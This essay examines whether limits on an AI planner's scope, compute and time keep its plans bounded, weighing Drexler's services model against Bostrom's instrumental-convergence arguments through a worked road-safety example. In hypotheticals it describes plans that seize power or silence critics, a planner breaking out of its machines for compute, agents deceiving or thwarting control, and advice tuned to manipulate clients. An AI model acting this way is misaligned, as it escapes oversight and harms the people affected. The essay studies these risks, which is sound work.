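# Do limits on scope, compute and time keep an AI planner's plans bounded?

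## What is being limited, and what could make a plan dangerous?

An AI planner is a computer system that produces a plan, a set of steps for someone or something else to carry out. Route finders and factory schedulers are older, simpler examples, and current language models can draft a business strategy or a research programme. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI worry about what a much more capable planner might propose, because a plan can be extremely good at reaching its goal but do so in a way that nobody would accept. One possible safeguard is to limit the planner by giving it a narrow goal, a fixed amount of computation and a deadline.

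In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler argues at length for thinking about AI this way. He pictures many services, each of which performs a defined task for a person or another program and then stops, whereas earlier writers had mostly pictured a single artificial mind with its own aims. Such services deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", and he holds that far-reaching schemes would only get in their way, however intelligent the system behind the service. The discussion site LessWrong defines an AI service in almost the same words and contrasts it with an agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unbounded period.

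The meaning of "bounded" is clear for translation, one of Drexler's recurring examples, because the job ends once the system has produced the translated text. It is less clear for a plan, because the job of writing the plan and the job it describes can differ enormously in size.

### One hour of work on a ten-year problem

In an imaginary city, 80 people a year die on the roads. The transport department gives an AI system one hour to write a plan that would halve that number within ten years. The system writes forty pages and stops. It is a service because it does only a defined job for a client. It is also a planner because the department's engineers, police and contractors would do everything the plan describes.

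Drexler treats such work as an ordinary service. He describes planning as relating means to ends, and he expects the means (materials, money and time) to be finite and the ends to be bounded in place, duration and value. Poole and Mackworth begin *Planning with Certainty*, a chapter of their AI textbook, by observing that an agent must reason about its future to achieve anything beyond the simplest goals. The traffic planner is a slightly odd case by that standard, because it reasons about the city's future and has essentially none of its own.

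*Plan content* means the actions a plan prescribes and the effects they would have if carried out. The content of the traffic plan might include rebuilt junctions, a lower speed limit and a bypass, as well as the lorries that the bypass would send through the next town. *Reach* is how far the effects extend in space, time and consequences. The bypass, for example, may stand for sixty years. Drexler notes that high-level plans guide actions spread over time, and that American nuclear strategy, developed over decades of revision, provides for overwhelming strikes at very short notice. He adds that people normally keep revising a long-term strategy after they adopt it, so adopting one need not commit them for the long term. That is a reasonable point about strategies, but a bypass is harder to revise than a strategy paper.

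The *scope* of the goal is the part of the world and the period of time that the goal is about, which here is the city's roads over the next ten years. Scope is different from reach. The next town, for example, is outside the scope but inside the reach.

### What "bounded time" can mean

The hour is the *planning time*, the clock time allowed for producing the plan. The ten years set the *completion deadline*, by which the city must have reached the goal. Someone who calls an AI task "bounded in time" may mean either, and here the two differ by a factor of nearly 90,000.

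There is also the *scoring horizon*, which is how far into the future a plan's results count towards its score. It is easy to confuse with the deadline. Suppose the city has two plans to choose from. The first pays for patrols and speed cameras out of a ten-year grant. Deaths drop to 40 a year at once, stay there for the ten years, and go back to 80 when the grant runs out. The second rebuilds the city's junctions, which takes so long that deaths stay at 80 a year for nine years. They fall to 40 in the tenth year and then settle at 20.

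Both plans meet the deadline, but which one scores better on total deaths depends on how many years are counted. Up to year ten, 400 people die under the patrol plan and 760 under the junction plan, so the patrols score better. Up to year forty, the totals are 400 + 30 × 80 = 2,800 for the patrols and 760 + 30 × 20 = 1,360 for the junctions, so the junctions score much better. The request, the hour and the target date are the same in both comparisons, and only the scoring horizon differs. A short horizon leaves the later deaths out of the total but doesn't prevent them.

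In AI textbooks, an agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it looks when it decides what to do. *Agent Design Space*, a section of one such textbook, sorts planners by their horizon. A finite-horizon planner looks a fixed number of steps ahead. An indefinite-horizon planner looks ahead to the goal, however many steps that takes, and ignores what it will do afterwards. An infinite-horizon planner plans on going on forever. These categories don't depend on how long the agent spends computing, and parts of the same machine can fall into different ones. *Agent Design Space* gives the example of a delivery robot. The module that keeps the robot stable has an infinite horizon, while bringing coffee to a particular person may be an indefinite-horizon task. The claim that a system works "in bounded time" is therefore not very informative unless we know which part of the system is bounded and whether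 the limit is on computing time or on how far ahead it plans.

### The planner's computer and the city's money

"Bounded resources" has the same problem. Suppose the department rents the machines for its one hour at a cost of $50. That pays for the planner's *compute budget*, the computation it may use on this one task. The budget excludes training, the earlier and usually far more expensive process that gave the system its abilities. If the plan calls for rebuilding 300 junctions at $1 million each, carrying it out would cost the city $300 million, six million times what it cost to produce the plan. The city might also need land, police hours and legal powers that the department does not yet have.

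The ratio itself is innocuous. An architect's drawings cost less than the building, which is much of the reason for paying an architect. But a cap on the $50 does not directly cap the $300 million. It might limit the larger sum indirectly, say by keeping the planner from working out anything very elaborate, but that needs an argument, because it doesn't follow just from calling the planner's resources "bounded".

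Drexler says that a conventional task description specifies the task's purpose, scope of action, allocated resources and permitted side effects. The traffic request states its purpose well enough and allocates an hour and some machines to writing the plan. It doesn't specify what measures the city may take, how much money it may spend on them or what side effects it will accept. People leave the same gaps when they hire a human consultant, who relies on common sense and some fear of embarrassment to fill them.

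### Steps that help with almost any goal

A very capable planner might fill the blanks with *instrumental subgoals*, which are useful for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such subgoals whatever they ultimately want. He discusses self-preservation, keeping one's goals unaltered, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. The reasoning is similar for each, since an agent is in a better position to reach its goal if it survives, still has that goal and has more means to pursue it. Even a narrow goal can用 lead to such subgoals. Drexler recalls a conversation from around 1990 in which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointed out that converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery would serve the goal of playing the best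 possible game of chess. Bostrom describes a tendency with exceptions. His argument for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends some way into the future. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more knowledge of its own, and one that lacks the technology to gather resources easily may find that gathering them isn't worth the effort. Much therefore depends on whether limited planners are among the exceptions.

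According to Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it might ultimately want, so we can't count on a sufficiently intelligent system to see that a traffic problem doesn't justify extreme measures. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and a system could be superb at all of this while caring only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about what is possible, and Bostrom says explicitly that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal might be hard in practice. Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, and begins by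 arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Under the thesis, intelligence doesn't guarantee restraint, but it doesn't require grand ambitions either. Drexler relies on this second point, which means that a brilliant system could apply all its ability to one modest task.

### Dangerous content without a dangerous planner

Bostrom writes about agents, which keep running and act on their own goals. The traffic planner stops after an hour and may have no goals of its own, but its plan can still contain the kind of step he describes.

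Suppose the main threat to the junction programme is that some future council will cancel it. The planner estimates that the ordinary plan has a 70 percent chance of reaching the target. Add a step that hands control of the streets to a board which no later council can dissolve, and the estimate rises to 85 percent. Any procedure that ranks plans by their chance of success will put the plan with the board on top. No lust for power is involved, just a sorted list. (Selecting an option that ranks high by some criterion is what researchers mean by *optimization*, and they can measure it in bits.)

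*Dangerous plan content* here means steps that gather power, remove obstacles or cause large side effects because those steps help the goal. The board gathers power. Buying the newspaper that campaigns against the new speed limits would remove an obstacle. A tax so heavy that half the residents move away would probably reduce road deaths, but its side effects would be far out of proportion to the benefit. Drexler describes "perverse plans", which act through unexpected mechanisms and have surprising side effects, and counts them as a major concern about powerful AI.

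The word "because" in that definition excludes harm from plain mistakes, such as a badly designed roundabout. A better planner will make fewer of those mistakes but is more likely to think of the board.

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a 2023 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group with a very pessimistic view of advanced AI, makes the strongest version of this argument. It says the danger lies in sequences of actions themselves, and that attributing it to murky "agents" or self-awareness is a misconception. The essay considers a plan drawn at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length, when all we know is that the plan would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as running a human brain as fast software. It claims that executing this plan would very probably kill everyone, because achieving such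 a hard goal usually takes knowledge and technology that would be enough for many other dangerous things, and because plans that also seize resources and eliminate threats are more likely to succeed.

This is an intuition about what most successful plans look like, and the essay offers no count or proof. Its author concedes in a note that a random draw is not a particularly good approximation of machine-learning systems. The goal also matters. Halving the road deaths in one city is much easier than emulating a brain, and many of the plans that would do it involve measures no more harmful than speed cameras. I think the thought experiment does establish the more modest point that one can ask whether a plan is dangerous without first settling what the plan's author wants.

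The planner's conduct is separate from the plan's content. If the system broke out of its rented machines to get more computing time, that would be misconduct during the hour, and the department would have good reason to guard against it. But the planner could keep to all its limits and still write a plan under which the city takes over every computer in the region. Having the planner only give advice doesn't help much. Drexler grants that advisory systems inevitably affect the world through what their clients do, which can blur the line between adviser and agent.

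Proposals for regulation limit different things. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that long-term planning agents in general have an incentive to deceive people and thwart their control. They would ban developers from building sufficiently capable ones and strictly control the resources needed to build them. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents based on their autonomous action sequences, which is much closer to regulating the content of plans. One advantage it cites is that, unlike existing measures of an agent's impact, this approach doesn't require someone to observe the state of the environment.

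Limits on scope, compute and time restrict the planner and its assignment. The transport department can set them before the hour begins and check afterwards that the system kept to them. Anything about the board, the newspaper or the tax would be in the forty-page plan. Do limits on the planner also limit what its plan proposes?

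## Why would bounded services produce bounded plans?

Drexler thinks that limits on a planner do much to limit its plans, but he never sets out the whole argument in one place. His report grew out of documents he shared online between 2016 and 2018, and its sections overlap. Rohin Shah, who summarized it for the AI Alignment Forum in *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, called it "gargantuan" and concentrated on the earlier chapters. The premises that matter for a planner come from several parts of the report and are roughly as follows, with section numbers in brackets.

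1. Practical tasks have natural bounds in scope and duration, and clients want them finished without undue cost or delay (19.6).
2. Instrumental subgoals go with goals of indefinite scope that concern the indefinite future. For a bounded task they bring no net benefit, and pursuing them gets in the way (19.4, II.4, II.7).
3. When an objective has bounds in space, time and scope, remote and long-term effects add nothing to the score, so the system does not actively optimize for them (8.4).
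4. When the score also includes a charge for resources and for unintended effects that matter to people, stronger optimization reduces those effects (8.4).
5. Planning itself takes resources. If computation is costly, optimization cuts back off-task modelling and search, which leaves less room for working out a perverse plan (8.5).
6. Competitive systems have to deliver results in bounded time with bounded resources, so they tend to lack off-task abilities (9.4).
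7. Design and planning fit this pattern, because they apply bounded means to bounded ends (26.2).

If all this is right, a planner could be extremely intelligent and still write plans that stay close to the job. Drexler concludes in the title of his section 26 that superintelligent-level systems "can safely provide design and planning services".

The bound here is on which parts of space and time can affect the system's score, not on what the system knows. Drexler expects a translation service to improve with indefinitely large collections of training text, and with deep knowledge of psychology, history and geophysics. But a translator that knows all about volcanoes doesn't score any higher by preventing an eruption. For the traffic planner, the region that affects the score is a whole city's roads for ten years, which is much larger than a page of text.

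The premises support three separate claims. The claim about motive is that a bounded service has no reason to form far-reaching plans. The claim about capacity is that it lacks the abilities or the computing time to form them. The claim about development is that the process that produced it never rewarded it for such plans. Any one of these could be true of a service without the others, and they differ somewhat in how convincing they are when the service's product is a plan.

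### A service has nothing to gain

The claim about motive rests on the premise that an instrumental step is worth taking only if its benefit to the goal outweighs the resources it uses. Suppose a translation service has ten seconds to translate a letter. Renting a second data centre would be expensive and take weeks, too late to help with the letter. Making sure that nobody switches the service off next year wouldn't help either. These steps aren't worth taking however clever the system is, and a cleverer system should recognise this more often.

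Drexler concludes from this and the orthogonality thesis that intelligence alone doesn't incline a system to gather power, "even if applied to broad problems that are themselves long-term".

He also argues that many services have no motives. A predictive model can be a fixed function that takes a situation and an action and returns the predicted outcome. Another function might take an outcome and predict whether people would approve of it. Such functions can draw on any amount of knowledge without pursuing a goal. One could build a planner from them by adding a routine that generates and ranks candidate plans.

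Minsky's chess machine, which would turn all accessible resources into chess hardware, is an awkward case for the first premise. Chess is a very narrow subject, and a single game ends. But if the machine is asked to play the best *possible* game, more hardware might always improve the result a little. An ordinary chess program is harmless partly because it plays against a clock on a fixed machine and cannot choose to buy more hardware. A task with a narrow subject is therefore bounded in the sense the argument needs only if there is also some limit on the resources the system may use or on how good a result the client wants.

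The comparison of costs and benefits works well for the traffic planner's own conduct, because the planner stops after an hour and has nothing to gain from surviving. But the comparison has to be made again for every step in the plan, using the city's costs and benefits over ten years. Setting up a board that no later council could dissolve would take some legal drafting and perhaps lose some goodwill. Although the board is useless to the planner, it is worth 15 percentage points to the department.

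Drexler recognizes that clients have motives of their own. After concluding that instrumental goals would impede a service, he adds that the human organizations or AI agents that employ services might naturally pursue those goals "hotly". In a heading, he writes that such goals arise "as intended services". A company that wants to dominate its market can ask for a plan to do so, and the service that writes the plan will be working as its designers meant it to.

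### Schemes cost computation

Drexler compares specialized AI systems to vehicles. A race car can't carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a land speed record, because optimizing a machine for one use removes what it would need for another. In the same way, he says, an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's path. Off-task abilities are expensive, so developers who care about cost will leave them out. He says well-optimized components of an AI development system will likewise have no spare time for planning world domination.

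The translation example is dated, because general-purpose language models now translate well and also write code and draft road-safety plans. Developers have often found it cheaper to train one broad model for thousands of tasks than to build a narrow one for each, so the pressure to save money has partly favoured broad models. A limit on computing time per task can still leave such a model no time for unrelated computation. But it doesn't remove the model's broad abilities, which came from a development process that, as Drexler notes, may use far more resources than any one service.

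Scope is harder to limit in planning than in translation because very little is off-task. Deaths on a city's roads, for example, depend on budgets, elections, newspapers and drivers' habits. A planner that can predict that a future council might cancel the junction programme already has most of the information it needs to suggest a way of stopping that council.

The department could try to keep the planner ignorant. Drexler points out that a system cannot perform a task that requires information it doesn't have, however intelligent it is. A planner with no information about city politics would probably not propose the board, but it would also miss the main threat to the programme and so write a worse plan. Keeping the planner ignorant would also be difficult since, as Drexler grants, inference can blur the limits of what a system knows. A planner with general knowledge of cities could guess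 that this one has a council and that councils change their minds.

Penalising planning time has a similar weakness. Suppose the planner can spend its last ten minutes either refining the list of junctions, which would raise the chance of success by 2 percentage points, or looking for a way to protect the programme politically, which would raise it by 15. A higher penalty per minute would remove the work on junctions first, because it yields less for the same time. In general, the penalty cuts whatever contributes least per minute, which includes some perverse schemes but not others.

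In his most careful statement of the point, Drexler writes that a system trained to serve other systems might perform unknown tasks, but that those tasks "will not be both costly and irrelevant to external objectives". Read literally, this excludes only tasks that meet both conditions. It allows tasks that use few resources, as well as tasks that use many but help with the job. It therefore allows working out the details of the board, which uses few resources and is helpful.

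The argument is still valuable because it counts against a familiar fear about advanced AI, that a machine would do its assigned work while devoting much of its computing power to some unrelated scheme of its own. Developers trying to cut costs would tend to remove that second activity, whether or not they understood what it was.

### What developers reward

The claim about development is easiest to see as a score. Drexler's section 8 in effect describes one with three parts:

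score = value of results within scope − charge for resources − charge for side effects

Suppose that meeting the traffic target is worth 100 points. The ordinary plan has a 70 percent chance of success, so its expected value is 70, while the plan with the board has an expected value of 85. If there are no penalties, or the penalties are the same for both plans, the plan with the board scores 15 points higher. If the developers subtract 20 points for taking the streets out of democratic control, its score drops to 65 and the ordinary plan scores higher. If they subtract 10, the plan with the board still scores higher, by 75 to 70. The penalty has to be larger than the step's advantage, and somebody has to think of penalizing that kind of effect. Stronger optimization makes the system more reliable at finding the highest-scoring plan, whichever plan that is.

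Without a penalty for side effects, lorries in the next town don't affect a plan's score. So, as Drexler says, the planner won't deliberately send them there. But it won't try to keep them out either, and an effect that nobody optimized for can be very large.

Drexler calls costs for resource use and off-task effects "natural conditions for AI services". This is persuasive for computation, because companies pay for their machines and already have reason to economize. He adds that developers can shape the system by charging it more than the market price for computation. But the lorries cost the company that sells the planning service nothing, so it has no ordinary business reason to charge its planner for such side effects.

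For effects that matter to people, Drexler relies on models that predict human approval. Developers would train these on large collections of news, history, law, fiction and other records of how people react to events, then test them with crowd-sourced challenges. Such a model would surely predict objections to a tax that drives out half the residents. The independent road-safety board might be harder to assess, because it sounds like good government and plenty of people would approve of it from a one-line description. The model would have to work out what the board could do in twenty years and predict what people would think of that.

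Developers also decide whether a planner learns to be persuasive at the expense of being right. Drexler warns that optimizing advice for its results favours manipulating the client's decision. Suppose the department accepts a dull plan 50 percent of the time, and the plan succeeds 80 percent of the time when accepted. It accepts a flashier plan 90 percent of the time, and that plan succeeds 60 percent of the time when accepted. If success requires acceptance, the dull plan succeeds 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent of the time overall and the flashy one 0.9 × 0.6 = 54 percent. Developers who reward overall results will therefore train the system to write flashy plans.

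His alternative is to score each plan by the results it would have *if* the client adopted it. The dull plan then wins by 80 to 60, and the system gains nothing by making a plan more persuasive. This seems an improvement, although he concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages have a perverse appeal. But it doesn't help with the board, because the plan with the board would still have the better chance if the department adopted it, by 85 to 70.

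### What the argument describes and what it recommends

In section 4 of his report, Drexler says that his model both describes how AI is developing and prescribes how it should develop. Several of the premises are descriptive. Most tasks that people pay for do end, and a slow, expensive service will lose customers. The premise about remote effects is closer to a matter of definition, since an effect that counts for nothing can't improve the score, but it applies only where somebody has bounded the objective. Penalties for side effects, approval models and scoring that doesn't reward salesmanship are mainly recommendations.

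Drexler regards the overlap as fortunate because people adopt safety measures more readily when the measures fit what they already do. That is sensible, but it also means that trouble is likely where the measures don't fit. For example, a company that writes plans for cities will save on computation without being told, but somebody will have to persuade or oblige it to count the harm to neighboring towns.

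Some clients, too, would prefer an unbounded service. Someone who wants money may prefer a system that keeps earning it, whereas someone who wants a translation is satisfied when it arrives. Drexler accepts that people may build highly adaptive agents with open-ended goals, and says that money-maximizers, for example, present "particularly difficult problems". In section 14 he also concedes that advanced services could help people build dangerous agents and empower those who intend harm. A group of connected services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He sees no sharp boundary between agents and non-agents, and says elsewhere that keeping to the services model by no means guarantees good outcomes, even when people apply it with good intentions.

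These are substantial concessions, but they mostly concern what people do with services and what happens when services interact. Section 14 doesn't address the case of a well-meaning client who asks a single, well-behaved planner for help and receives a plan with the board in it. He comes closest in section 8, where he says that optimization "can constrain the scope" for forming perverse plans, which is much weaker than saying that it prevents them.

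### The argument since 2019

Drexler has kept the core of his view since large language models became common, but he now supports it differently. In November 2025 he sent the subscribers to his newsletter an essay called *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*. It starts from the observation that every intelligence people have known arose through biological evolution, and that this has shaped our intuitions about intelligence itself. He develops the point in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on two years of the newsletter. Organisms that failed to preserve themselves left no descendants, whereas developers select AI models for how well they perform tasks. A model can therefore reason brilliantly about self-preservation, he says, without being organized around it. (He also remarks that the title of the earlier essay "drops important qualifiers, of course".)

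This repeats the claim about motive, but bases it more on how developers select systems than on where tasks end. He says much less about whether systems would lack the capacity to write far-reaching plans. A model that can reason brilliantly about self-preservation can presumably write such a plan, so its safety must come from something other than a lack of ability.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he also narrows the disagreement with researchers who expect AI systems to seek power. He accepts that a system which persistently pursued unbounded goals would favour acquiring resources and preserving itself, and might get around its constraints. But he denies that high capability brings such goals with it, because he thinks they depend on design choices and task structure. He lists deceptive behaviour and specification gaming among the remaining risks, and treats them as engineering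 and governance problems.

His larger change is to place much of the safety in the organization around the planner. Several models propose competing plans, and others criticize them. People compare the proposals and choose one, with AI systems advising them about problems and trade-offs. Specialized systems then carry out bounded tasks with fixed budgets and authority, while monitors report what happens and the planners revise their plans. He compares this with the way institutions build spacecraft that no one person fully understands. He argues that the results can be trustworthy even if some components are not.

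For the traffic plan, this is a more direct safeguard than most of the 2019 premises, because it examines the contents of the forty-page plan. A rival planner could point out what the board would do to later councils, and the department could remove the board from the plan. This works only if the rival recognizes the problem and the department objects to it. A department under pressure to meet its target might prefer to keep the board. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* offers a partial answer by suggesting that plans should include plans for revising them. A board that no later council can dissolve is hard to reconcile with that, so the department could reject it on those grounds alone. The department would then be applying a rule about the content of plans, in addition to any limit on the planner.

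He also writes there that for a bounded assignment "optimization means minimizing—not maximizing—resource consumption". That fairly describes what most clients want done with their money, but a plan that spends little can still take a lot of control. Suppose the department insists on an 85 percent chance of meeting its target. One plan gets there by rebuilding another 60 junctions at $1 million each. Another keeps the original programme and sets up the board, for $1 million in legal fees. A planner that minimizes spending will choose the board because it costs $59 million less.

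## Does a goal of limited scope limit the effort a plan calls for?

Even if a department asks only about its own roads for the next ten years, the plan it gets may not be small. The best-known argument that a small goal can lead to a large plan comes from Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse plays a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and the broomstick keeps fetching water until the workshop floods.

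Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an article in an online reference work on AI safety, restates the scene as a problem in decision theory. The film gives no deadline, so the article adds one of 1pm. The broom gets a score, or *utility*, of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 percent full by then and 0 otherwise. This goal seems thoroughly limited, because it concerns one cauldron, ignores everything after 1pm, and a few buckets should be enough to earn the top score.

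Suppose, though, that the broom is an *expected-utility maximizer*. It chooses the course of action with the highest average score, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Since success scores 1 and failure scores 0, the average is just the probability of success:

expected utility = 1 × P(full) + 0 × P(not full) = P(full)

When the cauldron looks full, P(full) is high but still below 1, because the broom's cameras might be faulty or its memory of the pouring might be wrong. (Cromwell's rule, a maxim of probability theory, advises against ever giving an uncertain claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1.) Another bucket would help if the cauldron had a slow leak, so it raises P(full) slightly. The bucket after that raises it slightly more. There can therefore be an endless series of policies, π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on, each of which takes more effort than the one before and has a higher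 expected utility:

E[U | π₁] < E[U | π₂] < E[U | π₃] < … < 1

Extra effort soon yields only tiny gains in the probability of success, but a maximizer still prefers the plan with the higher probability. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) describes a broom that is 99.9 percent sure the cauldron is full. If it has resources to spare, it will always look for ways to use them to push that probability higher.

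The argument depends on each extra step raising the probability that the cauldron is full. The hundredth bucket might knock the cauldron over, in which case the broom should not add it. But a capable maximizer could then patch the cauldron or post a second broom to guard it, and would stop only when nothing else it could do would raise that probability.

If Mickey had asked for a written plan, the planner would only have had to write a line for each bucket, whereas the broom has to carry every one. If the planner ranks plans by P(full), adding "fetch one more bucket" to almost any plan raises its rank. The same applies to the traffic request if the department counts 40 or fewer deaths a year as success and anything more as failure. More junctions, a reserve fund and a second team of engineers would each improve the odds a little. The department wanted to halve road deaths, but the top-ranked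 plan would be designed to make that as close to certain as possible, which is a much bigger project.

### Counting ten paperclips

The extra effort may also go into checking. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarizes his example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. An eleventh paperclip is worth nothing to the agent, but once it appears to have made ten, it always gains more by becoming surer of the count than by stopping. It can recount them, build a better counting instrument, and then build computers to look for errors in the counts. Bostrom calls this kind of failure *infrastructure profusion*, in which an AI system turns most of the available resources into infrastructure for its goal.

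Endless checking of this sort is the *over-verification problem*. A check raises the chance of success only if it might reveal a fault that someone can still correct. Recounting paperclips can help, because an agent that finds only nine can make another. Counting the city's road deaths more carefully at the end of year ten would not help, because by then it is too late to prevent them. Inspecting the junctions in year three could still save lives, so a planner that maximizes the chance of success might keep adding inspectors, and then people to check their work.

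People don't usually behave like this. A shopkeeper who has counted the till twice goes home, because a third count would use up the evening and almost certainly give the same answer. A time limit might also help with over-verification, but the shopkeeper stops without one. One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* makes the same point about machines, saying that nobody would pay the electricity bill for such an indecisive maximizer. Bostrom's argument allows for this, since he assumes that further checks use up nothing that matters to the agent.

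### Paying for each check

Drexler denies that assumption for AI services because he expects their scores to include a penalty for using resources. Suppose a job succeeds with probability 0.95, and each check cuts the remaining chance of failure by 90%. Success adds 1 point to the score, and each check subtracts 0.001 points.

| Checks | Chance of success | Gain from the last check | Score after the charge |
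|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | – | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.045 | 0.994 |
| 2 | 0.9995 | 0.0045 | 0.9975 |
| 3 | 0.99995 | 0.00045 | 0.99695 |

The gain from a third check is smaller than the penalty for making it, so the planner stops after two. Without a penalty for checks, it would never stop checking, because the gains in the third column never reach zero.

The developers don't have to set the charge precisely. The *n*th check gains 0.045 ÷ 10ⁿ⁻¹, so lowering the charge to a tenth adds only one more check. Even at a charge of one millionth of a point, the planner stops after five checks. The charge has a larger effect on the number of checks if the gains shrink slowly. If each check removes only 1 percent of the remaining risk, the planner makes 161 checks at a charge of 0.0001 and 390 at a charge of 0.00001.

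However fast the gains shrink, all possible checks together can add at most 0.05 to the chance of success, so a planner that pays for its checks will never spend more than 0.05 points on them. That limit is $5 million if the client values success at $100 million, and $500 million if the client values it at $10 billion, which would pay for a lot of checking but still a finite amount.

This is a good reply to the broomstick argument, but it covers only the resources to which somebody has attached a penalty. Suppose each check by the department's own engineers deducts 0.001 points from the planner's score, while checks on a neighboring university's idle computers deduct nothing. Two checks by the engineers give a score of 0.9975, while ten on the university's computers give a score above 0.9999, so the planner will use the computers and keep adding checks. Increasing the penalty for the engineers'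 checks would only strengthen the case for avoiding them. An incomplete set of penalties can thus shift effort to the people and machines it leaves out.

A traffic plan can demand a lot of work that barely appears in the department's budget. For example, it might require each of the city's 500,000 drivers to spend ten minutes a week filling in a safety log, which would take more than 83,000 hours of their time every week.

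One suggestion in the comments on *Superintelligence 12* is to limit an AI system's energy use and to "(somehow)" include all activity under its control. That would cover any extra brooms the broom enchanted, but almost nothing a planner's plan would use, because the planner doesn't control the engineers or the drivers. The limit would have to count everything the *plan* would use, including resources that belong to people who never agreed to take part.

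Arbital warns that a limited overall goal isn't enough to limit a plan's effort if some part of the system has an unlimited goal, such as improving memory efficiency as far as possible. For example, one component of a traffic planner might try to predict vehicle movements as accurately as possible, and so recommend sensors on every lamp post even though the main goal needs only a rough forecast.

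### Accepting a plan that is good enough

The other main reply is to stop asking for the best plan. A *satisficer* accepts any option that meets a set standard. In Arbital's version, the broom accepts any policy with an expected utility of at least 0.95, which here means at least a 95 percent chance of a full cauldron. A policy with a 99.999 percent chance counts as no better than one that just meets the standard, so the broom has no reason to keep improving its plan and can fill the cauldron and stop.

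Flooding the workshop also gives a very good chance of a full cauldron, so it meets the standard. So does filling the cauldron by 1pm and then destroying the world. The rule removes the reason to prefer the extreme policies but doesn't forbid them.

Which traffic plans are acceptable depends on where the department sets the standard. At 70 percent, both the ordinary plan and the plan with the permanent road-safety board are acceptable, but at 80 percent only the plan with the board is. A demanding standard can therefore rule out the modest plans and leave the drastic ones.

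If several plans are acceptable, the result depends on how the planner searches. A planner that starts from the city's existing programme and stops at the first acceptable variation will probably produce something fairly conventional. One that tries the shortest plans first might choose the tax that drives half the residents away, since that takes a single sentence to write. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, which Stuart Armstrong posted on LessWrong in 2011, notes that a satisficer isn't well defined until someone specifies what it does with two acceptable options. Exact ties are rare for a maximizer but routine for a satisficer. (*Quantilizers*, which choose at random from a top-ranking share of options, are one proposal for settling them.)

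Armstrong himself objects that a satisficer which can rewrite itself can easily meet its standard by becoming a maximizer. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility, so its expected result is at least as good as a satisficer's. One reader supplied a case in which the switch is necessary. Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected prize of at least 9 paperclips from a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and she gets 10 if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so before the toss she can expect only ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. If she first turns herself into a maximizer, she will refuse the 9 and can expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets her standard.

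Sally could get the same result by deciding in advance to refuse the first offer. A planner makes that kind of decision because it chooses a whole course of action at once. If it stops after an hour, it has no later choices for which it would need to rewrite itself, so I don't think self-modification is the main worry here. A more relevant point for plans, from another comment under Armstrong's post, is that building a maximizer is often a simple way to satisfy a modest standard, and the maximizer may carry on after that standard is met. For example, the traffic plan could call for an automated road authority with unlimited powers and an instruction to minimize deaths. That might easily meet the 70 percent standard, but the authority would keep trying to reduce deaths below 40 a year.

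More recent designs aim for an exact value instead of a minimum. The simplest algorithms in *Aspiration Based Non-Maximizing AI Agent Designs* try to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a given number. If the target were exactly 70 percent, the plan with the board would miss it, with an estimate of 85 percent. But the planner could keep the board and drop enough junctions to bring the estimate back down to 70, so limiting how well the plan should work doesn't limit the means it uses.

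### Everything the goal leaves out

Mickey's goal also leaves out the workshop floor. Soares lists this kind of omission as a separate difficulty from maximizing. He quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's warning that if an objective depends on only some of the variables a system can affect, optimizing it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, if the traffic request covers only deaths, travel time doesn't affect the score. Every reduction in the speed limit makes fatal crashes a little less likely, so the highest-scoring limit might be walking pace.

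A narrow goal can make this problem worse, because it leaves more of the world out of the score. A plan that does even slightly better on the goal then scores higher, however much trouble it causes to anything the score leaves out.

Drexler proposes penalizing side effects to prevent this. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) illustrates the need for such a penalty with a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box and will probably knock over a vase on the way. Its designers wanted it to move the box subject to common-sense constraints, but those are hard to list. The paper suggests penalizing "change to the environment" in general, or limiting the total impact the system may have. It gives two reasons why such general measures might work. The same side effects, such as broken furniture, are bad for many tasks, so one solution might work for many of them. Side effects also tend to be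 harmful, because they disturb surroundings that people may have arranged to suit themselves.

Drexler refers to a related proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), they hope to make many unsafe goals safe by requiring that the AI system have little effect on the world. One challenge is to define a small effect. One intuitive idea is that an action has low impact if any difference it makes disappears into chaotic, unpredictable processes, as ripples in a pond do. Another challenge is that a system that changes nothing is safe but useless, so they suggest specific loopholes that permit the intended effect.

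Such an exemption would be tricky for road safety. Halving the deaths saves 40 people a year, who will go on to take jobs, have children and vote, all of which changes the city in large and lasting ways. An exemption for "fewer deaths" has to cover those changes too, or the plan will be penalized for succeeding. But if it covers everything that follows from fewer deaths, it might also cover effects the department would hate.

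According to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), designers of such a penalty must choose a baseline to compare the world with, a measure of how far the world has departed from it, and the penalty's strength. None of these choices is easy for the traffic plan.

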